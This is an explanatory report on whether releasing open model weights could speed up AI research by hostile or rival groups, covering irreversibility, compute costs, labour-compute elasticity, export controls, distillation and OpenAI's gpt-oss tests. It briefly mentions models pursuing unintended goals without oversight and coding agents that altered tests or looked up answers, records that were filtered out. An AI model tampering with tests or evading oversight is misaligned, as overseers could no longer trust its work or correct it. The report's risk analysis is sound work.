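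Another safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For the gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biology knowledge. But it also concentrated on science, mathematics and coding, the skills that AI research needs, and a developer could not remove those without ruining the model for most users. The developer could leave out its own unpublished research, which would deny recipients some shortcuts but would not stop a capable model from helping with widely known methods.

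Besides being misused, a model that works on its successors might pursue goals that its developer did not intend. Careful oversight is one defence against this, and one of Google's reasons for preventing theft is that someone might run a highly capable model "without adequate control and oversight". Publishing the weights creates the same risk with many more operators. Some would oversee the model carefully, but the developer could not require them all to do so.

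### Why a developer cannot take a release back

OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b. The finished file is 60.8 gibibytes, which someone can copy in about nine minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Once a few thousand people have copied it, deleting the original from the developer's website does very little to limit access to the model.

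OpenAI says in the model card that after release it has no way "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". This matters because Google may revise a model's safety case after deployment in light of incidents, and OpenAI promises to review safeguards that turn out not to work. Such a review can lead to a new filter or a shutdown if the model is hosted, but to a warning and a better next release if its weights have been published.

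The model can also become more capable after the developer has tested it, because users can give it better tools, let it work for longer, combine many copies or train it further. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may eventually do.

The same weights can perform differently depending on how people use them. On a benchmark of expert-level questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 5.2% at its lowest reasoning setting without tools and 19.0% at its highest with tools. OpenAI knew about these settings before release and could take them into account, but it could not test methods that nobody had yet invented.

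Improvements of this kind could be especially important for AI research because the model can help make them. A group could use a released model to write better tools for running it or to prepare data for training it further, though their progress would depend on their computing power and skill. Even so, a test result just below a threshold on release day is much less reassuring for a published model than for a hosted one, which the developer can retest and withdraw if necessary.

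Withholding a model is easier to reverse than releasing it. A developer that keeps the weights today can publish them later, although it can't recover the research and products that people would have built in the meantime. Released weights can't be withdrawn, so a developer that expects to learn something important soon has a reason to wait, even when release looks slightly better on current evidence.

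### What six months of waiting could be worth

In an example with invented numbers, a developer must choose between releasing a model now and deciding in six months. The model will be useful for two half-years and then obsolete. If the developer publishes it, the public gains 10 units of benefit in each half-year. There is a 90% chance that publication is harmless and a 10% chance that the model gives a hostile group enough help with AI research to cause 150 units of harm, whenever the release happens. Nobody else is about to publish an equally capable model.

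Releasing now brings a guaranteed benefit of 20 and an expected harm of 0.1 × 150 = 15, so its expected value is 5. A developer choosing only between releasing now and permanent secrecy, which has a value of 0, would release.

Now suppose that six months of testing will show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer loses the first half-year's benefit by waiting. If the model is harmless, the developer then releases the weights and the public gains 10. If it is dangerous, the developer keeps the weights and the payoff is 0. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 5 for immediate release, so waiting is better even though immediate release is better than never releasing.

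Real tests are less reliable. Let *d* be the chance that testing recognises a dangerous model, and assume that it never condemns a harmless one. The developer now publishes unless the test finds a danger, so the expected value is

10 × (1 − 0.1*d*) − 15 × (1 − *d*) = 14*d* − 5.

With *d* = 0.5, this comes to 2, and releasing now is better. Waiting is better only if the tests would catch more than 10/14, or about 71%, of dangerous models. If the developer learns nothing from the delay, its only effect is that the public loses half a year of benefit.

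These conclusions depend heavily on the numbers. If the possible harm were 300 units instead of 150, releasing now would have an expected value of −10, and waiting for a perfect test would still be worth 9. If the harm were only 50, releasing now would be worth 15, more than waiting. In the example, the harm is also as large after six months as before. Waiting is worth more if defenders can use the time to prepare, and probably less if a rival is likely to publish a similar model in the meantime.

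The developer may have an option between full release and complete secrecy. Suppose vetted partners host the model during the six months, and the public gains 6 units instead of the 10 that open weights would bring. If the partners can prevent serious harm and the test at the end is perfect, the expected value is 6 + 9 = 15. This is much better than either alternative, because the public gets some benefit while the developer is still learning.

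A developer might learn a great deal about a model's research ability by waiting six months before release. Google and OpenAI both count acceleration that shows up only after a model has been in use, and a developer that publishes the weights on the day training ends must decide without that evidence.

Hosting would also let the developer see how much the model helps outsiders before they have the weights. If a small university group and a better-equipped institute both improved their own models only slightly faster with it than with the best public weights, that would be some reason to think a release was safe. If either group progressed much faster, the developer could still withhold the weights.

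## What recipients can do with the weights when compute is scarce

A group that wants a downloaded model to do AI research needs computing power to run copies of the model as researchers (inference compute) and to test their ideas (experiment compute). The same chips can often do either job, so a group with few chips must choose between running more copies and running more experiments.

Experiments seem to take most of the research compute at leading companies. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models. They found no data on how much compute companies use for inference in their own research.

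### Hardware for one copy and for thousands of agents

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is large and people have published measurements of it. Whether today's open models can do enough of a researcher's work is a separate question. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but the published files come to about 1.56 terabytes. According to *Kimi K3*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Moonshot packs the 4-bit weights in groups of 32, which need scaling factors, and leaves some layers at higher precision. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves a lot of calculation but little memory, since the next token may need different parameters.

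An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need twelve chips. Servers usually hold eight, so one copy takes two servers. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a recipe for a widely used serving program, also specifies two. On Moonshot AI's download page, a user reported running one copy on 16 H200s, but only after abandoning vLLM, which used too much memory on those chips. The copy generated 16.8 tokens per second for a single request and about 147 per second in total for 54 simultaneous requests.

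Memory limits this set-up more than speed does. With the weights loaded, the 16 chips had room for about 309,000 tokens of working text, or fewer than 6,000 for each of the 54 requests. An agent in the middle of a long programming task might need 100,000 tokens, and only three such agents would fit at once.

Newer chips do better. Lambda, a cloud company, ran 32 requests of about 10,000 tokens each on 16 B200s, at 9.3 tokens per second per request. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports an agentic coding test in which each user got 50 tokens per second and each GB300 chip handled 8,047 tokens per second. That total appears to include both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. If an agent reads 100 tokens for every one it writes, a chip can serve about 1.6 agents at 50 written tokens per second each (8,047 / 101 / 50).

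The table scales these measurements up, assuming every agent runs continuously. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once, so the last column shows roughly what a recipient would need to match that number.

| Chips and task | Agents served | Tokens per second each | Chips for 1,000 agents | Chips for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, short requests | 54 per 16 chips | 2.7 | about 300 | about 8,900 |
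| B200, medium requests | 32 per 16 chips | 9.3 | about 500 | about 15,000 |
| GB300, agentic coding | 1.6 per chip | 50 | about 630 | about 18,800 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because a GB300 agent writes about 18 times as fast as an H200 agent and works on longer tasks. The GB300 row also depends heavily on how many tokens agents are assumed to read for each one they write. 30,000 agents would need only about 3,900 chips if they read 20 tokens for each one they wrote, and fewer if they also spent hours waiting for experiments to finish.

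SemiAnalysis puts the cost on GB300s at 8 cents per million tokens, which works out at about $2.30 per chip per hour. On the assumptions in the table, 100 agents would cost about $1.3 million a year and 30,000 would cost about $380 million, excluding the cost of experiments.

Better software can lower these costs after the release. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that speculative decoding raised the speed for each user on 16 GB300s from 118 to 370 tokens per second. In this method, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. But recipients can't always save money by running more agents on each chip. When CoreWeave, another cloud company, doubled simultaneous requests on GB200s from 16 to 32, the output of each chip fell by more than half.

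### How much difference more researchers make

Suppose a recipient can afford the agents. How much more research it gets done depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists often describe this with the production function

*Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*),

where *Y* is research output, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour (human or AI), and *a* sets how much weight compute gets. The number *r* determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1, the scarcer input holds back the whole laboratory. Above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At exactly 1, where *r* is 0, the function becomes *K*^*a* × *L*^(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.5 this is the square-root formula used earlier for the university group and the state institute.

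A laboratory with *K* = 1, *L* = 1 and *a* = 0.5 has an output of 1. Suppose its labour is multiplied by 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and output becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. At an elasticity of 1, output becomes √100 = 10. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and output becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² = 30.25. The table shows the same calculation for recipients with a hundredth of the laboratory's compute.

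| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original laboratory, labour × 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Recipient, 1/100 of the compute, labour × 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Recipient, 1/100 of the compute, original labour | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, a hundred times the labour raises the recipient's output by only 1%. If it is 2, output rises 84-fold, and a recipient with almost no experiment compute gets nearly as much done as the original laboratory would with the same number of agents. Anyone who thinks the weights are harmless without a large data centre is assuming an elasticity well below 1.

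The middle row is a favorable case for the recipient, though, because it combines little compute for experiments with plenty for agents. If compute for both is scarce, the bottom row is more realistic, and the recipient stays far behind even at an elasticity of 2.

*Y* also measures research effort, and progress rises more slowly than effort because researchers working in parallel repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for this by raising effort to a power below 1. If the power were 0.5, a 30-fold rise in effort would speed up progress about 5.5 times. The paper omits compute for experiments, so its results on when AI can replace human researchers do not show whether a lack of experiments would hold the AI back.

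### Estimates of the compute bottleneck

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the only direct estimates for AI companies. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by using far more compute per employee, and the strength of that response gives the elasticity.

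Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. But models also grew enormously over the decade. If researchers must test ideas on a nearly full-sized model, their progress depends on how many such experiments the company can afford, and each one became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

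The worst weakness is in the data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, and from it they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Their data therefore contain no variation in the number of full-sized experiments a company could run, which the lower estimate depends on. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to their assumptions. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it dropped to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1. Both also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, in which they call their earlier findings inconclusive.

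Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that scarce compute limits research less than it seems to. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited supply of expert researchers could at most double the laboratory's output in the example above, and he thinks ceilings this low are implausible. Such researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, stop failing runs early and try more ideas on small models. They could also do work that needs few experiments, such as building better tools for an existing model. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that later experiments need.

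The best reply is that small experiments may give misleading results. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of algorithms for initial training has improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They give an extreme example in which capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. A developer with 100 of each reaches 10,000. A recipient with the same algorithms but *T* = 1 reaches only 1, because it has too little compute to make use of them. If capability were *A* × *T*, the recipient would reach 100. Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation that is more hopeful for small laboratories. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and a group with few chips would look for different methods.

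Better algorithms that reduce the compute each experiment needs might not help much either. Whitfill and Wu point out that these improvements also make the leading models effectively larger, so the number of full-sized experiments stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, whether progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or compute. Their test multiplies three numbers and checks whether the product exceeds 1:

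- how much algorithms improve for each unit of research effort, which they put at 1 because both roughly tripled each year;
- how much research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which nobody has measured;
- how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, about 6.5.

The unmeasured number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point has to make research more than about 15% more productive. They offer a rough comparison: Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. That works out to about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

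This result depends on the estimates used. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of initial training only. The paper also lists a newer estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement for the whole process of making a model. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 15% threshold could also be too low. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, and the calculation leaves this out for lack of data on spending. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year, the threshold rises to about 23%.

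So the elasticity could plausibly be above or below 1, and none of these estimates should reassure or alarm anyone very much. Ho and Whitfill (2025) say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about how much extra AI researchers would speed up progress. A company could find out more by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but admit that it is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would get done with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

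### Four recipients compared

The next example uses invented numbers. The original developer has 1,000 researchers and one unit of experiment compute. An agent running on its newly released weights does as much work as one researcher, and an agent on the best weights already public does a fifth as much. The rival developer has 1,000 researchers, 30,000 agents and a private model whose agents each do 80% as much as an agent on the released weights. The state has 100 researchers and 20,000 agents, the start-up has 20 researchers and 100 agents, and the individual works alone with two agents.

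| Recipient | Experiment compute | Labour before and after, in researchers | Speed-up at elasticity 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival frontier developer | 1/2 | 25,000 → 31,000 | none | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| State with large data centres | 1/5 | 4,100 → 20,100 | 1.04 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Start-up renting cloud capacity | 1/1,000 | 40 → 120 | 1.02 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Individual | 1/1,000,000 | 1.4 → 3 | none | 1.5 | 2.1 |

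At an elasticity of 0.5, the release makes little difference to any of the four recipients. They could all already run agents on public or private models, and they already couldn't run enough experiments.

The rival's gain depends on how good its own model is. In the table it has a strong one and gains little from the release. If its agents had been no better than the public ones, its labour would rise from 7,000 to 31,000, and at an elasticity of 1 its research would go about twice as fast. A well-funded company that has fallen behind is therefore one of the most worrying recipients, because it has the chips and the staff, and the model may be the main thing it lacks.

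The state gains the most in the table because it has machines to spare and few researchers. At an elasticity of 1, it produces about twice what the original developer did before using any AI. In practice, its agents would also need data, training code and people able to judge their results. Some of that may come with the weights. Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that Moonshot published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure alongside the model.

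The start-up could do more research than before, though it would still be a minor part of the field. Its output would be about 1% of the original developer's output without AI at an elasticity of 1, and less than 4% at an elasticity of 2. It could skip the expensive initial training by starting from the released weights, which it could improve with further training or better tools, or use to train smaller models on their outputs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project of about the size a start-up could run. Nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97% of a measured gap in performance. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A start-up would do best on tasks like this one, which had a clear score and evidently needed only modest experiments.

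A release gives every start-up the weights at once, and a thousand start-ups would together have about as much compute for experiments as the original developer. But they couldn't pool that compute for one large experiment, and many would try the same ideas.

An individual can't easily run such a model on their own hardware. Featherless' *How to run Kimi K3 locally* puts the hardware at about $740,000, although Featherless sells hosted access and so benefits from a high figure. It is more realistic to pay a host. At the prices SemiAnalysis lists for Moonshot's own service, an agent that writes 50 tokens per second and rereads 100 stored tokens for each token it writes costs about $8 an hour. Individuals could have bought that service without a release, but the weights give them a choice of hosts and, if a host permits it, the freedom to alter the model. One person might well find a good idea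 this way, but would need somebody else's chips to test it at scale.

Released weights would change the pace of research mainly for recipients that have a lot of compute but no comparable model, and only if extra labour can partly replace experiments.

### Export controls

Once the weights are public, access to chips is the main thing governments can still restrict. The American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are the best-known example. Such limits can reduce both the number of agents a state runs and the experiments it has enough compute to run.

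If controls leave the state in the table with a tenth of its compute for both running agents and running experiments, its output falls by about 90% at all three elasticities. If it can still run its 20,000 agents on older or domestic chips and loses only nine tenths of its experiment compute, its output falls by 90% at an elasticity of 0.5, 68% at 1 and only 12% at 2. At an elasticity of 2, controls aimed at the chips for large training runs would therefore do little to slow it down.

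Evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed on how easily a state could run agents without the best chips. Moonshot tested the model on H200s and on other vendors' processors, which Yicai takes as a sign that running it does not depend on Nvidia. But the 16 H200s in the user's report could run only about three agents at once on long tasks. In SemiAnalysis' coding test, AMD's MI355X handled about a fifth as many tokens per second as a GB300. A state could make up for slower chips by using more of them, but it would need more money and electricity. It might also rent restricted chips in another country, unless the controls cover cloud services.

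Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, doubts some people's expectation that AI self-improvement will make America's current lead over China permanent. Publishing the weights of the model that does the improving would make a permanent lead even less likely, because the lead would then depend on chips, data and unpublished methods.

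## How distillation spreads a released model's abilities

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student can be much smaller, and therefore much cheaper to run. A start-up that can't afford to run Kimi K3 all year can still benefit from it if somebody else runs it for a month and publishes the outputs, because the start-up can train a smaller model on them.

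### How a teacher trains a student

Nvidia used distillation to teach a model to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on its chips. AI research needs this skill because faster kernels make training cheaper. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company built about 100,000 examples with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The pipeline produced several candidate programs for each task. Nvidia discarded any that failed to compile or gave wrong numbers, timed the rest and kept the fastest. It then trained the student model to predict these programs one token at a time.

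A program can't check every kind of answer. For multiple-choice questions written by a Qwen model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 answer each question several times and kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. This removes occasional errors, but not mistakes DeepSeek-V3 makes consistently.

Longer tasks need more elaborate filters, because the student learns from a full record of commands, results and edits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a bad record in which an agent with a frozen terminal repeated the same useless action 819 times over 1,241 turns. The agent wrote fresh reasoning each time, so every turn looked fine by itself. The institute caught the fault by checking whether the agent's observations ever changed.

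Some developers also keep failed attempts, which may still contain useful steps, such as finding the right file. *Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) published 207,489 records of agents trying to fix software bugs, including 65,244 successful attempts. It left out records in which the agent ran out of turns, altered the tests or looked up the answer in the project's history.

### What the weights add to the text

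A teacher's text shows which token it chose, but its weights also reveal the probability it gave to every alternative. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes this as a richer signal. The student learns by reducing the difference between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured as

Σ *p*ₜ ln(*p*ₜ / *p*ₛ),

where *p*ₜ is the teacher's probability for a token and *p*ₛ the student's. If the teacher gives three possible tokens 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%, the difference is about 0.18. It falls to zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

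With the weights, a developer can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts the task itself and the teacher scores every token. If the student writes a token that it gave a probability of 40% and the teacher gave 10%, the score is ln(0.1 / 0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely. The student gets feedback on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't encounter if it only copied the teacher's text. *SODA* (2026) notes that the standard method doesn't work with an interface that returns only text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a substitute that trains a separate model to judge the student's answers.

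Having the weights doesn't always make these methods practical. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens. Models from different developers often split it differently, so the method is easiest to use within one model family. In *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026), for example, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters teaches one with 9 billion.

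Anyone with the weights can also see the teacher's full reasoning, which some closed models hide. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on outputs from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone and 52–55% after training on the commercial models' reasoning. On MATH, a harder set, the reasoning raised scores only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The student scored under 1% on GSM8K before training, so learning to write out its steps at all probably accounts for much of its gain there. Still, the experiment shows that people can distil from closed models too.

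A recipient who has the weights also doesn't depend on an account that could be suspended, and only hardware limits how much output they can generate. The Open-SWE-Traces dataset contains about 6.8 billion tokens of teacher output. At the speed and cost that SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3 in agentic coding, 32 GB300 chips could generate that much in about a month for roughly $54,000, not counting discarded attempts. The recipient can also train the teacher further before distilling it, for example to improve it at the subject the student needs to learn.

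### The DeepSeek-R1 students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and six smaller student models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made the students by training existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table gives percentage scores from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and includes GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model of the time that did not use long reasoning.

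| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The student with 32 billion parameters is about a twentieth of R1's size, but it scored about nine tenths as high as R1 in each column. The smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did much worse than GPT-4o at science and programming.

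DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. After more than 10,000 steps, which used a lot of computing power, this model scored 47.0% on the mathematics test. The student of the same size, which learned by copying a strong teacher, scored 72.6%.

### Open models as teachers for other developers

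By 2026, developers were routinely using one another's open models as teachers. Nvidia took programming solutions from gpt-oss-120b, terminal work from DeepSeek-V3.2, and difficult web searches from MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1. Among smaller projects, *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) used Kimi K2 to teach a software agent, and *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to teach Qwen3-8B. Developers also distil their own models, as Meta did to produce the open-weight Muse Glimmer, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

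The Institute of Foundation Models generated training data for its K2-Horizon models with Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, among others. It also used 16.6 million examples from 30 public datasets, more than nine tenths of them from Nvidia. Nvidia relies heavily on DeepSeek, Qwen and gpt-oss to produce its own data, so K2-Horizon was probably trained on some of those models' outputs too. The institute published its six models, most of its training data and the code for making the rest, which other developers can use to train further models.

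The largest K2-Horizon model has 375 billion parameters and does well against other open models at coding and agentic work, but lags on expert-level science. The 36-billion-parameter version takes up 75 gigabytes and fits on one H200 chip, whereas Kimi K3 needs at least twelve. The smallest version can run on a phone.

Licences treat this use differently. The K2-Horizon models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict training on a model's outputs. But *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Nvidia dataset made with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Under the dataset's terms, anyone who distributes a model trained on it must follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia started with a public set of more than 97,000 research records written by gpt-oss-120b and kept about 21,700, dropping those whose source documents it couldn't clear for commercial use. These obligations matter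 to companies with lawyers, but they would do little to stop a hostile group, and they become harder to trace each time somebody mixes one dataset into another.

### Short problems and long tasks

The strongest evidence for distillation comes from short problems with answers that a program can check. AI research tasks take longer, and an early error can spoil everything that follows. Software engineering is the closest well-measured comparison. Ahmad and colleagues trained a Qwen model that has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion per token. The table compares its best scores with those of Qwen3.5-122B, the teacher model that supplied the training records that lack written-out reasoning.

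| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 51.6% | 61.7% | 72.0% | about 50% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.5% | 57.1% | 68.3% | about 68% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 28.4% | 36.8% | 53.6% | about 33% |

The shares are rough because the agents did not all use the same software. Distillation clearly helped, but it helped least on SWE-bench Pro, where the student's final score was also lowest. Adding reinforcement learning may help further. *SWE-Master* (2026) combined it with teachers' records and brought an older 32-billion-parameter model to 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

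A student model that is slightly worse than its teacher at single tasks can be much worse at whole projects. Suppose a project has five stages, each as hard as an average SWE-bench Verified problem, and one failure ruins it. The teacher would finish 19% of such projects (0.72⁵) and the student 9% (0.617⁵). The student's score on a single stage is 86% of the teacher's, but it would finish less than half as many projects. Real agents can notice and repair some failures, which would narrow the gap if the student were as good at repairs as the teacher.

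There is some reason to doubt that it would be. Ahmad and colleagues' student model got stuck in loops in 5–10% of cases in one of the two agent programs they tried. It also did slightly worse when it wrote out its reasoning, even though the training examples with reasoning came from MiniMax-M2.5, the stronger of the two teachers. They suspect that a model needs more training to learn to reason than to learn which actions to take.

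### Why the best model may not be the best teacher

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) tested three open models as teachers for the same 35-billion-parameter student model. The student had to answer questions about long documents, which the experimenters had altered so that no model could answer from memory. It was scored on a benchmark called CL-bench, where it began at 13.7%.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student after copying | After reinforcement learning as well |
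|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 24.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | not tried |

Kimi K3 was the strongest teacher but produced the weakest student. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which concerns cybersecurity models, suggests a reason. Smaller students learned reliably from teachers that spelled out their reasoning, but students with fewer than about 300 billion parameters did not learn reliably from the terse reasoning typical of models at Kimi K3's level. A small model may be unable to fill in steps that a large model leaves out. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) adds that even small differences in style accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, until the student is in a situation its training did not cover.

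This could slow the spread of research ability from a very capable open model to models that fit on one chip, but probably not for long. Someone with the weights could train the teacher to give fuller explanations, or use it to train a medium-sized model first.

Students also pick up habits unrelated to ability. In one snapshot of the K2-Horizon data, 9.2% of examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" setting that nobody had mentioned, and the institute had to filter them out. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) cites evidence that a student can improve even when the reasoning in its training examples is shuffled, so a higher score may partly reflect a better answer format.

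Training on reasoning records also takes a lot of compute. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found in *Scale or Reason?* (2025) that these records are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. A developer could use the same compute to train a larger student on short answers. They found that reasoning was worth the extra compute only for open-ended tasks and students with at least 7 billion parameters.

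The abilities a student model gains depend heavily on what its training examples cover. The student distilled from Qwen3.8-2.4T improved at handling long documents, following instructions and solving abstract puzzles, but its programming hardly changed and its recall of facts got slightly worse. Its training examples covered neither programming nor general knowledge, so this result doesn't mean that those abilities can't transfer.

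### Can students overtake their teachers?

One objection to worrying about distillation is that student models stay weaker than their teachers and so can't advance the best systems. DeepSeek's student models all scored below their teacher, R1, and DeepSeek thought that progress beyond current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

But a student can outperform its teacher on a narrow task. After reinforcement learning, the student of GLM-5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than its teacher on CL-bench. The student of Qwen3.8-2.4T led its teacher by only 0.7 points, or about 13 of 1,899 tasks, which could easily be chance. Both students scored lower than their teachers on a related benchmark that neither student had trained for.

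Filtering helps explain how a student model can overtake its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but given 64 attempts it solved 90.0% at least once. A developer that keeps only the correct attempts gets training examples for problems that the teacher usually fails. The Institute of Foundation Models also used an adviser model that could see the reference solution and give hints without revealing it. The share of tasks with at least one success rose from 54% to 73%, though some of the failed tasks would presumably have succeeded on a second try without hints. Both methods need a way to recognise a correct answer, which a developer often lacks when judging a new research idea.

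Distillation can also be part of building a large model. Nvidia trained more than ten specialised teacher models for Nemotron 3 Ultra, distilled them into a single student model, then trained new teachers from the improved student and repeated the process. A well-equipped recipient could apply the same method to downloaded weights. The result might surpass the original model, but much of the improvement would come from the recipient's own training and compute.

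### The consequence for release decisions

Even if student models never advanced the best systems, they could help people who start far behind. One well-equipped group can run a large model for a few weeks, and thousands of others can then use the smaller models trained on its output. A developer that counts only the organizations able to run its model will therefore underestimate how many people the release could help.

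The benefit to small groups is mostly cheaper research labour, which adds little if a shortage of experiment compute is what holds them back.

The danger also depends on which models people can already distill. If a new model produces students no better than those of the best existing open model, distillation adds little to the risk of releasing it. A developer could check by training one copy of a small model on examples generated by each and comparing the two students on research tasks. It should try more than one way of generating the examples, because a single attempt using examples with terse reasoning could make a dangerous model look harmless.

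## The self-improvement tests before the release of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Before the release, OpenAI ran three tests of how well the models could do AI research. It also retrained the larger model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity, but did not do the same for AI research. Its reasons for leaving out AI research were acceptable for a model of this ability but would be much weaker for a more capable one.

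### Three tests of AI research ability

SWE-bench Verified is a public collection of bugs reported in real programs. The model receives a program's code and a description of the bug, and must write a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. OpenAI used 477 of the problems and measured how often a model solved them in a single attempt.

OpenAI built the test it calls OpenAI PRs from its own code. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program. OpenAI gave the model the code as it stood before an employee's change and asked it to make the same change from a written description. Hidden tests again checked the result. OpenAI uses this test to measure progress towards automating its research engineers' job.

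PaperBench requires much more work. The model must reproduce a recent machine learning paper from scratch, which means understanding its contribution, writing the code and running the experiments. Rubrics divide the work for the full set of 20 papers into 8,316 small parts. OpenAI used 10 of the papers, each of which needed less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and did not let the model browse the web.

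The main comparison models were o3 and o4-mini, two closed reasoning models that OpenAI already offered.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b 62.4%, gpt-oss-20b 60.7%, o4-mini 68.1%, o3 69.1% |
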